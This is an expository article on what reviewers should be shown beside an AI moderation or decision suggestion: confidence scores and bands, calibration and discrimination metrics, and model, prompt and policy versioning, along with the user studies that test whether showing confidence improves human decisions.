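# What reviewers should be told about an AI suggestion: confidence bands and the versions of the model, prompt and policy

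## What a reviewer sees next to an AI suggestion

In AI-assisted review, an AI system proposes what to do with a case and a person, the reviewer, decides. The system might give a content moderator a label for a post, a loan officer a score for an applicant, a clinician a draft diagnosis, or a programmer a code change. Each proposal is a suggestion, so it has no effect until the reviewer accepts, edits or rejects it, and the reviewer is responsible for the decision.

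The software can also show, next to the suggestion, how confident the AI is and which model, instructions and version of the rules produced the suggestion. Each of these facts takes up screen space and a little of the reviewer's attention in every case, so the designer has to ask which of them help a reviewer accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones.

### The review task

Many moderation cases never reach a person. Machine-learning classifiers now do the first round of moderation on almost all major social media platforms, and people mostly handle edge cases and appeals, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). The AI's confidence often determines which cases go to a reviewer. For example, one sample rule in AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition*, a guide to Amazon's image-analysis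 service, sends a person every image whose nudity label scores below 60 out of 100, plus a random 5% of those that score above 90. The reviewer therefore sees doubtful and near-certain cases mixed together, but none that score between 60 and 90. The service can also return the reason an image went to human review, according to AWS's *detect-moderation-labels*. It seems useful to tell reviewers whether an image is a doubtful case or part of a routine audit.

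The reviewer then looks at the case and the AI's suggestion, and accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. Editing might mean replacing "remove" with "hide from minors", or rewriting one paragraph of a draft. Finally, the software records the decision. If it also records the suggestion, someone can later work out how often the two differed and which was right.

A reviewer can accept a wrong AI suggestion, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls overreliance, or reject a correct one, which it calls underreliance. The distinction goes back at least to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley wrote about the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

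Neither failure shows up in a simple count of correct decisions. Suppose the AI is right on 95 cases in 100 and a reviewer accepts every suggestion. The reviewer makes 95 correct decisions, perhaps more than a colleague who judges more independently, but has contributed nothing, and all five errors are overreliance. Telling this reviewer to be more suspicious will catch some of the five wrong suggestions but also lead them to reject some of the 95 correct ones. A fact on the screen is worth showing if it helps the reviewer tell the wrong suggestions from the correct ones.

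Some researchers count overreliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records people's decisions before and after they see the AI's advice, and counts overreliance only when someone switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. This isolates the harm done by the advice itself, because it excludes people who would have got the case wrong anyway. But it requires a first decision made without the advice, which a working review queue doesn't collect if it shows the suggestion from the start.

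Both ways of counting also need a standard for what "right" means. In moderation, the usual standard is the written policy as specialists interpret it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest applies this standard. Policy experts label a reference set of posts, and a combination of model and prompt has to do well enough on that set before the company uses it. When the policy changes, a suggestion that was right under the old version can become wrong.

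### An invented screen

This example, including the version names, is invented. A moderator opens a comment that another user has reported as harassment. Beside the comment, the screen shows the following.

- Suggestion: remove
- Confidence: high (0.86)
- Model version: guard-2026-08-14
- Prompt template: version 12
- Policy: harassment rules, edition of 1 September 2026

Real systems record the same kinds of facts, though not always all of them. A sample AWS record for an image contains the label "Weapon Violence", a confidence of 97.3 and the model version "3.0", but has no field for a prompt or policy. Pinterest's labelling system, which Dobi and colleagues describe, produces a label, a reason and a confidence for each post, and stores them with the prompt, policy and model versions. The system measures how often users see violating posts and doesn't take any down, so its records serve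 analysts more than moderators.

The number 0.86 is a confidence score, meant to estimate how likely the suggestion is to be right. If the score is calibrated, about 86 of every 100 suggestions with that score are right. A moderator could use the score to decide how closely to check this comment compared with the next one.

"High" is a confidence band, a single label for a range of scores. Someone chose where the range begins, and 0.86 might count as medium on another platform. Bands also have uses unrelated to reviewers. The bands in Google Cloud's *Class Likelihood (3.15.0)* run from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and Google says they are meant to keep results stable for its customers when it upgrades the model. This is convenient for customers' software, but a reviewer who sees only the band may not notice that the underlying scores have changed.

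The word "confidence" can also mislead reviewers. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, the model estimates the probability that a post violates the policy. The system labels the post a violation when that probability reaches a cut-off, which the team sets to get the balance of errors it wants. With a cut-off of 0.3, a post that scores 0.35 would get the suggestion "remove" even though the model estimates a 65% chance that it doesn't violate the policy. A screen can show either the probability of a violation or the probability that the suggestion is right, and the reviewer needs to know which.

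The model version identifies the exact trained model, so a moderator who has learned how a model behaves, for example that it tends to misread sarcasm, can check whether it is still the one in use. The identifier must be precise to be useful. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a dated name for the company's free moderation model, but the sample code in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide calls "omni-moderation-latest", a name that can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Amazon's service lets customers add an adapter, a small custom extension of the base model, and names it in the record. If the adapter has expired, the service uses the base model and omits the field, so the missing field is the only sign of the switch.

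A prompt template is the fixed set of instructions into which the software inserts each case before sending it to a language model. The template shows the moderator what information the model received, but a label such as "version 12" does so only for moderators who have read that version. The sample template that Liu and colleagues print has slots for the post, the account's name and biography, its stated country, its follower count and its recent posts. A moderator who knows that the model received only the comment, and not the quarrel that led up to it, has a concrete reason to look at the quarrel.

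The policy version is the dated edition of the rules the suggestion is based on. The moderator can compare it with the edition they have to enforce today.

The model version, prompt template and policy version together make up the configuration. Unlike the confidence score, which can differ with every suggestion, the configuration stays the same until someone changes the system. Every suggestion in an ordinary day's queue therefore carries the same three identifiers, which cannot help a moderator tell a right suggestion from a wrong one. The identifiers become useful when the configuration changes, or when one queue contains suggestions from two configurations, as happens if a company tries out a new model on part of its traffic.

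Each fact about a suggestion can go on the screen, one click away or in a log. Reviewers see a fact on the screen every time, whether they want it or not. A fact one click away takes none of the reviewer's attention until a doubt arises, but the reviewer has to think of clicking. A fact in a log cannot affect the decision on the case, though it can help the people who check decisions later. Dobi and colleagues use their stored records this way. When the measured rate of violations jumps, analysts can query the database to trace the jump to particular posts, labels and reasons. Pinterest's policy prompts run to roughly 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is far too much to read beside every case, so a moderator's screen could show at most an identifier and a link.

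### Where the confidence score comes from

The 0.86 on the invented screen could be the product of quite different calculations, and the reviewer cannot tell which from the number.

The oldest kind of confidence score comes from a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort cases into fixed categories. It gives each category a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but may not behave like one. When OpenAI replaced its moderation classifier, Kivlichan wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the new scores represented the probability of a violation more accurately than before and would be more consistent across future models. This is the company's own account, but it implies that the earlier scores were less reliable on both counts.

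A language model writes its answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software can read off the probability of the token that carries the label, such as "true" or "remove". This number depends on all the text that comes before the token. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five small open models had already given to factual questions and varied only the text in front of them. The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt under which the models had written them. A "high" confidence band may therefore mean something different after a team rewords its prompt template.

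Written reasoning distorts token probabilities in another way. Many current models reason through a case in text before they give the label. By then the reasoning usually contains the conclusion, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1 even if the earlier reasoning was uncertain. Liu and colleagues at Meta found this problem and had the model reason through the same case several times, then averaged the label probabilities, which moved some of the extreme scores back towards the middle. On one task, this raised the share of violations the system could catch at 90% precision by 3 to 5 percentage points, with little further gain beyond four runs. Some commercial services don't return token probabilities, so their customers can't use this method.

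The easiest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model to give one, say from 0 to 100, along with its answer. Models tend to overstate their confidence when prompted this way, as *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that give near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. Models also favour a handful of round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B judge whether sentences were positive or negative. It gave only eight different confidence scores across the dataset, and more than half of its answers had a score of exactly 95%.

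With so few distinct values, there are few places to put the cut-offs between bands. When the least confident 23.6% of the sentences were set aside, the model was right on 97.9% of the rest. The next possible cut-off raised accuracy to 98.7%, but it meant setting aside 39.7% of the sentences, and in a review operation people have to read the cases that are set aside. Merdjanovska and colleagues got much finer scores by weighting each digit of the stated number by its token probability, which again requires access to those probabilities. They then needed to set aside only 28.1% to pass 98%. They saw the same bunching in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of both of these models and may do better.

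The remaining method is to put the same case to the model several times and count how often the answers agree. Four runs can give only 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and they cost about four times as much as one. More seriously, a model can make the same mistake every time. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that agreement does not guarantee correctness. Some researchers instead compare answers from different models, because these often make different mistakes.

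### When the policy is part of the prompt

The invented screen lists the prompt template and the policy as separate items. In many systems they are hardly separate at all.

A trained classifier learns a policy from examples. People label posts according to the rules, and engineers train the model on those labels. A change in the rules requires new labels and retraining, and a reviewer would see it as a new model version. A language model can instead apply policy text placed directly in its prompt, a shortcut that Palla, Redondo García, Hauff and colleagues (2025) named in *Policy-as-Prompt*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models built to classify messages under whatever policy a developer supplies.

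Liu and colleagues write the arrangement as a formula:

prompt = instruction + policy + content

The content changes with every case. If the policy team edits one sentence of the rules, the prompt changes for every case from then on, even if nobody has touched the instruction or the model. An engineer can also change the prompt without changing the policy, by rewording the instruction and leaving the rules alone. If a log has only a single version number for the whole prompt, a reader cannot tell which of the two happened. Measurement is needed to find out how much either kind of edit alters the suggestions.

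Some edits fall between the two. Palla and colleagues show a prompt that adds sample posts, some violating and some not, to the policy text. Swapping one sample for another may change how the model interprets a rule while the official policy and its date stay the same. In a position paper, Neumann and colleagues raise the related concern that the policy text in the prompt is a translation for a machine and may not carry everything in the moderators' own guidelines. They also point out that the model developer's instructions take priority over the customer's, and none of the version numbers on the invented screen would cover those instructions.

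The practical danger for the moderator is that a suggestion may be based on out-of-date rules. Suppose the platform issues a new edition of its harassment rules on 1 October, and the reported comment has been in the queue since the day before. The suggestion still reads "remove" with high confidence, but the 0.86 refers to the old edition. The moderator can tell this only by checking the policy line and remembering which edition is in force.

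## What theory says a confidence score is worth to a reviewer

Two properties of a confidence score matter to a reviewer. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often suggestions are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right suggestions from wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration can only be measured over a set of cases. Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single suggestion is either right or wrong, so a score of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the suggestion is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong.

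Few cases share exactly the same score, so engineers usually sort them into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share that was right. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) credits to Naeini and colleagues (2015):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of suggestions, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are right, and conf_b is their average score. Suppose 1,000 suggestions fall into two bins. The first holds 600 with an average score of 0.90, and 85% of them are right. The second holds 400 with an average score of 0.70, and 55% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.09. Lane points out that calibration errors can cancel inside a bin. A model that is overconfident about sarcasm and underconfident about threats may look well calibrated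 overall.

A calibrated score can also be useless. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases and gives every suggestion a score of 0.80. Its ECE is zero, but the reviewer has no reason to check one suggestion more closely than another. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that this constant score does at least as well as honest, varied scores under every calibration measure in earlier use. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of a similar problem with very accurate models. A model that is right 96% of the time and always reports 0.98 has an ECE of only 0.02.

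The ECE can even get worse as a score becomes more useful. In an example adapted from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), an AI makes one wrong suggestion and one right one and scores both 0.50, so the ECE is zero. If the AI instead scores the wrong one 0.49 and the right one 0.51, the ECE calculated without bins rises to 0.49, even though the reviewer can now use the scores to tell which suggestion to trust.

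The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right suggestion has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant score of 0.80 has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though scores that were well calibrated would then be too low. A buyer who wants to know whether a score will help reviewers should therefore ask the supplier for both the AUC and a measure of calibration.

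### When to accept a suggestion

Calibration matters because it lets a reviewer weigh the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a suggestion is right, c_a the cost of accepting a wrong suggestion and c_r the cost of rejecting a right one. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_a, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × c_r. Accepting is cheaper when

p > c_a / (c_a + c_r)

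If accepting a wrong suggestion does 4 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 1, the threshold for accepting is a score of 0.8. At a score of 0.86, the expected harm is 0.56 from accepting and 0.86 from rejecting. At 0.75, it is 1.00 from accepting and 0.75 from rejecting, so the reviewer should reject the suggestion even though it is probably right.

The harm from accepting a wrong suggestion may depend on what the AI suggests. Wrongly removing a comment silences someone, while wrongly keeping it leaves a target exposed to abuse. If a platform considers one worse than the other, "remove" and "keep" suggestions need different confidence thresholds.

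Reviewers can usually also check a case carefully. Suppose a check costs 0.3 and always reveals the right answer. With the same costs of 4 and 1, checking has the lowest expected cost for any score between 0.3 and 0.925. A reviewer with these costs would use the score mainly to decide which cases to check.

A confidence band that runs from 0.7 to 0.9 hides whether a suggestion's score is above or below this reviewer's threshold of 0.8. If the band holds 100 suggestions, half with a calibrated score of 0.72 and half with 0.88, a reviewer who sees only the band and has no time for checks can either accept them all or reject them all. Both choices have an expected loss of 80. A reviewer who sees the scores rejects the first half and accepts the second, which reduces the expected loss to 60.

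Moving the edge of the band to 0.8 solves this problem, but only for reviewers with these costs and no information of their own. Suppose a moderator reads the earlier messages in a thread and finds evidence that doubles the odds that the suggestion is right. If it is independent of the AI's evidence, a score of 0.72 rises to about 0.84 and the moderator should accept. A score of 0.55 rises only to about 0.71 and the moderator should still reject. Both original scores fall in the same band below 0.8.

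### An example with 1,000 suggestions

The threshold rule treats the reviewer's alternative to accepting a suggestion as given. In practice, a reviewer who doubts a suggestion decides the case alone, so the value of the confidence score depends on how well they do that.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 suggestions. It puts 700 in a high band, where 95% are right, and 300 in a low band, where 60% are right. The AI alone gets 665 + 180 = 845 cases right. Now suppose a reviewer accepts every suggestion in the high band and decides the low-band cases without the AI's help.

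| Who decides the 300 low-band cases | Share right | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60% | 845 |
| A stronger reviewer | 70% | 875 |
| A weaker reviewer | 55% | 830 |

Both reviewers use the bands in the same sensible way, but the stronger one adds 30 right decisions and the weaker one loses 15. The confidence score helps only if the reviewer is better than the AI on the doubtful cases. Researchers call it complementarity when a person with AI assistance does better than either the person or the AI alone. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, say that this requires people to recognise when they should use the AI. The weaker reviewer in the example recognises the doubtful cases but still reduces the number of right decisions.

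A reviewer's accuracy across all cases is a poor guide here, since cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. An organisation has to measure its reviewers' accuracy on cases in the low-confidence band to learn whether they resemble the first or the second.

It should count the cost of mistakes as well as the number of right decisions. If reviewers accept every AI suggestion in the low band, they accept 120 wrong ones at a cost of 4 each, or 480 in total. The weaker reviewer makes 135 mistakes there. If 40 of those are wrong suggestions they accepted, at 4 each, and 95 are right ones they rejected, at 1 each, the total is only 255, so by this measure using the weaker reviewer is better than accepting everything.

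### Whether less detail can ever help

A perfectly rational reviewer can never gain from seeing bands instead of scores. They can work out the band from the score, so they can use the scores to follow any rule they could follow with the bands. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states his theorem as the result that blurring a signal cannot raise the expected result in any decision problem. By the same reasoning, showing a model version or policy date cannot hurt a perfectly rational reviewer, who can simply ignore it.

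Blackwell's theorem gives no general ranking of two signals when neither can be produced by adding noise to the other. For example, it does not rank confidence bands cut at 0.7 and 0.9 against bands cut only at 0.8. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.8 is better off with the single cut, while one with a threshold of 0.9 is better off with the two cuts.

The theorem assumes that reviewers are Bayesians, who revise probabilities exactly as probability theory prescribes, and real reviewers don't. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) finds that the full guarantee, in which more information is never worse and sometimes strictly better, holds only for Bayesians. Many other ways of updating still ensure that some information is no worse than none, but a designer can't use that to decide whether to replace bands with scores.

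*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more informative data can lead to worse results when the person using them follows a suboptimal rule. For the 100 suggestions scored 0.72 or 0.88, a reviewer who sees the scores and accepts anything above 0.70 incurs a loss of 80. If the coarser label "medium" prompts the same reviewer to check every case, at 0.3 each, the loss falls to 30.

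Even a fully rational reviewer can make worse decisions with AI advice if checking takes effort. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. In one example, a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment helps a little if the patient is at low risk, helps a lot if the disease is severe, and does harm if the patient has a condition that rules the treatment out. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have improved the decision. The paper's measure of decision quality leaves out the effort of testing, because an organisation often sees the decision but not the effort behind it.

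They prove that advice cannot do harm when there are only two possible states of the world, whatever the payoffs, for a broad class of checking costs. A reviewer who asks only whether a suggestion is right or wrong is therefore safe in their model. Advice can do harm when there are three or more states, for example when a comment could be harmless, unsuitable for minors or abusive. In those cases, gradually making the advice more informative can first worsen decisions and then improve them. A mediocre score might then be worse than none, though a mathematical model cannot show how often that happens in real review work.

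### Scores that fit the reviewer's own confidence

Contrary to the assumption so far, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that calibration is not enough to make a score usable, because reviewers also have their own view of a case. A reviewer may have information that the model lacks, which is one of the main reasons to have a reviewer.

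Their argument is about the probability of an outcome, such as a policy violation, not the probability that the suggestion is right. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a moderator forms a first impression of each of 400 comments, and the AI gives each comment a violation score of 0.4 or 0.6. Each cell of the table covers 100 comments and shows the share that actually violate the policy.

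| | Moderator's impression: probably fine | Moderator's impression: probably a violation |
|---|---|---|
| AI score 0.4 | 10% | 70% |
| AI score 0.6 | 80% | 40% |

The AI's scores are perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the comments in the first row and 60% in the second are violations. The moderator's impressions are also informative, as 55% of the comments they find suspicious are violations, against 45% of the rest. But only 40% of the comments that get the higher score and seem suspicious to the moderator are violations. This could happen if crude jokes between friends tend to get the higher score and also seem suspicious to the moderator.

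The best policy is to remove the comments that only the moderator or only the AI finds suspicious and keep those that both do. This gets 300 of the 400 right, but any sensible moderator would find it perverse. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when both their own confidence and the AI's go up. The best rule that meets this condition gets only 280 right. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated but every rule that meets the condition does worse than the best policy.

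The scores avoid the problem if they are aligned with the reviewer's confidence. Write h for the reviewer's confidence that the outcome is present, before seeing the AI's score, and b for the score. Alignment is perfect if

P(outcome | h, b) ≤ P(outcome | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Perfect alignment means that if the reviewer and the AI both find one case more suspicious than another, that case is at least as likely to be a violation. The maximum alignment error is the largest breach of this condition. In the table it is 0.4, the gap between 80% and 40% in the second row. With perfect alignment, at least one rule that is rational in this sense is the best possible rule.

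One way to do this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's score separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence. In the example, when the moderator thinks a comment is probably a violation, the software would change the AI's 0.6 to 0.4 and its 0.4 to 0.7. When the moderator thinks the comment is probably fine, the software would change 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.1. The moderator could then remove every comment with an adjusted score above 0.5 and get 300 right.

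This remedy requires the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the score, which takes time in every case. A correction based on old judgements could also become inaccurate if the reviewer's confidence changes. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) proposes that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the theory by reanalysing 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States. The participants gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The AUC in this table measures how well a confidence value separates the two possible answers.

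| Task | Maximum alignment error | ECE | AUC, AI alone | AUC, people alone | AUC, people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the city in a photo | 0.013 | 0.066 | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
| Dating a painting | 0.058 | 0.084 | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.085 | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Guessing income from census data | 0.298 | 0.109 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

People did better with the AI than without it on every task, but they outperformed the AI working alone only on the city photos, where alignment was best, and the margin was 0.3 points. This is weak evidence that alignment helps, because there are only four tasks, they differ in many ways, and the AI for the city photos was also the best calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution and call for an experiment that varies alignment within one task.

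### The card-game experiment

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black, and stated their confidence that it was red. The player then saw the AI's confidence and could change both answers. Each point won was worth £0.12.

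The AI was calibrated by design. For each confidence value it gave, half the piles contained somewhat more red cards than the value implied and half somewhat fewer. The researchers changed the alignment by choosing which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, these cards made the piles with more red than the AI's value look less red than they were, and the others look redder. Among piles with the same AI value, players were therefore more confident of red where there was less of it. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group, 0.06 in a second group that saw an unbiased sample, and 0.10 in a third that saw cards biased in the opposite direction.

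The researchers counted a guess as right if it matched the majority colour of the whole pile. When the first guess was wrong, players in the two better aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the right one than players in the least aligned group. When the first guess was right, they were 1 or 2 points less likely to keep it. Better calibration doesn't explain the advantage, because the measured expected calibration error was lower in the least aligned group (0.036) than in the other two (0.055 and 0.090), according to an appendix in the preprint by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez.

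A fourth group saw cards chosen as in the least aligned group, but the researchers had corrected the AI's scores by multicalibration, using data from 302 other players. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12. Players did about 2 points better whether their first guess was wrong or right, although the evidence for the gain after a wrong guess was weak.

For someone designing a review screen, the 2 points are a better guide than the 15. The three original groups saw different cards, and in the least aligned group the AI disagreed with the players less often, which gave them fewer chances to correct a mistake. A designer can change the scores shown beside the cases in a queue, but not which cases arrive. The correction in the fourth group was only partial. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a better correction to have a larger effect, but they haven't shown that it does.

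Alignment might also help reviewers learn when to trust an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) calculates how much a learner loses over T cases compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. If the learner has H levels of confidence and the AI has B, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, it grows no faster than √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on the number of AI levels. For example, an aligned reviewer who has four levels of confidence and sees ten possible AI scores has four cut-offs to learn instead of 40 separate decisions.

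The first formula also gives a reason to use bands. Replacing 100 possible scores with four bands divides B by 25 and the worst-case bound by five. Blackwell's theorem does not show this benefit because it assumes that the reviewer already knows what every score means.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested their result by running learning algorithms on recorded data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster on every task except the census one. Nobody has shown in these studies that human reviewers learn the same way. The analysis also assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every case, which a moderator seldom does, and that the AI model stays the same. If a new model version changes what a score of 0.8 means, the cut-offs a reviewer learned with the old version may be wrong.

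## Experiments that show or hide the confidence score

Researchers can test directly whether a confidence score helps by randomly splitting people into two groups, giving both the same suggestions, and showing the score to only one group. They have mostly done this online, with paid members of the public who sort short cases into two categories. A score can change which suggestions people accept without making their final decisions more accurate, so a useful experiment measures both acceptance and accuracy.

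### Acceptance changed but accuracy did not

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an experiment with 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. The workers saw eight facts about a person in 1994 US census data, such as age and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more. They gave their own answer, saw some information from the AI, and then chose between their answer and the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each right final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

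Half the workers saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 that the model is right about similar people. The scores were well calibrated. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence ranges between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence cases were overrepresented. On these cases, the AI was right 75% of the time and the workers alone were right 65% of the time.

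Showing workers the AI's confidence score changed when they accepted its answer. Workers who didn't see the score switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw it switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch a little less often when it was below 60%. But their final answers were no more accurate than those of workers who saw no score.

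Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the same cases were hard for both the AI and the workers. When the AI's confidence was high, the workers usually agreed with it already, so there was little to gain from trusting it more. When its confidence was low, the workers were still slightly less accurate than the AI, like the weaker reviewer in the earlier 1,000-suggestion example.

But only 36 people saw the score, and they were spread over four versions of the task, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three percentage points.

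In one of those variations, the researchers told half the workers that the AI did not know the person's marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and marked it on the screen as extra information for the worker. This made no detectable difference to how often they accepted the AI's answer. Their reaction was reasonable, because the model was almost as accurate without marital status as with it (83% against 84% on ordinary test cases). The result suggests that a reviewer won't necessarily gain much from learning that the model lacked a fact, even an important one.

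### Confidence with and without an explanation

Designers often want to show a reason for the suggestion as well as a score. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the reason adds anything. The researchers recruited 1,626 people for three tasks and chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In two of the tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants decided whether a review was positive, and the AI was right 84% of the time. The third task used logic questions from a law school admission test, and the AI was right 65% of the time. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

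On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right. People shown the AI's suggestion and its confidence got 89%, which also beat the AI alone. On the other two tasks, the combination again did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation, such as highlighting the words that had most influenced the model, produced no significant further gain on any task. With highlighted words, people got 88% of the beer reviews right.

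The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have encouraged people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. On the book reviews, an explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes themselves.

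Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the suggestion without its confidence score, because they considered showing both a stronger baseline. The rise from 82% to 89% is therefore the combined effect of the suggestion and the score, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from the score.

They also tried something close to a two-band display, splitting the 50 reviews in each review task at the AI's median confidence, about 89%. The AI was right in 24 of the 25 suggestions above that line and 18 of the 25 below it. For suggestions below the line, the screen also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with those suggestions less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

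### Experiments in which the score improved decisions

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, did include the missing group. They recruited 445 people through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, and gave each 40 cases from one of three datasets. Participants predicted a person's income, whether someone was a good credit risk, or whether a student would pass. The AI was right on 88%, 76% and 82% of these cases respectively. One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a chart of its probability.

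People who saw the probability were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The groups were nearly equal in size, so the test statistics can be used to estimate roughly that the probability helped about a quarter as much as the prediction itself. Participants' confidence in their own answers also tracked their accuracy more closely when they saw the probability, and they took no longer to decide.

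Only 2 of the 150 participants who saw the prediction alone did better than the AI, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw the probability. Seeing the probability helped people make better use of the AI, but nearly everyone would have done at least as well by copying its answers.

These probabilities were also better than those a reviewer is likely to see. For each case, Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies, ran the model on all of them and looked at the spread of its answers. They then checked the quality of the estimates against the known answers before showing them to anyone. They say that this method is not meant for live systems, where nobody knows the answers in advance, and that poorer estimates might not help.

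In a second experiment, 600 people saw the uncertainty in one of four formats: a single probability or a range of probabilities, each drawn as either a needle on a scale or a set of dots. The format made no significant difference to accuracy. A designer can probably choose a simple chart over an elaborate one without losing much accuracy, but the experiment didn't test broad bands such as "high" and "low", which discard much more information.

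*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 272 people, about 50 in each group. The participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right about 32 of them.

| What participants saw | Average share right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The suggestion only | 79.0% |
| The suggestion, after being told that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
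| The suggestion and its confidence | 82.5% |
| The suggestion and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The group with confidence scores averaged 33 right answers, one more than the AI. It scored 3.5 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the suggestion, or about 1.4 more cases in 40. Designers would most like to rely on this comparison, but the researchers tested each group's score only against the group without AI, which they had recruited separately. In their regression, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.7 points, so the lead is only suggestive.

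The score had this effect even though the researchers had arranged for half of the AI's eight mistakes to have high confidence scores. People who saw the score followed fewer of the wrong suggestions with low scores, and more of those with high scores, than people who saw only the suggestion.

The last row of the table describes an alternative to the confidence score. Behzad and colleagues trained a second, simpler model to sort people into groups according to how often the AI was right about them. Participants then saw the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals", such as 82.5%. They did about as well with this figure as with the confidence score. The group figure might suit a moderation team that has measured how often its AI is right about certain kinds of comments, such as sarcastic ones, but has no reliable score for each comment.

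### Facts about the whole system

Like a constant score, a statement such as "this AI is right 80% of the time" doesn't help people pick out wrong suggestions, but it might help them decide how much to rely on the AI in general. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, such a statement made people more likely to follow the AI, but their accuracy was only 0.6 points higher than with the suggestion alone.

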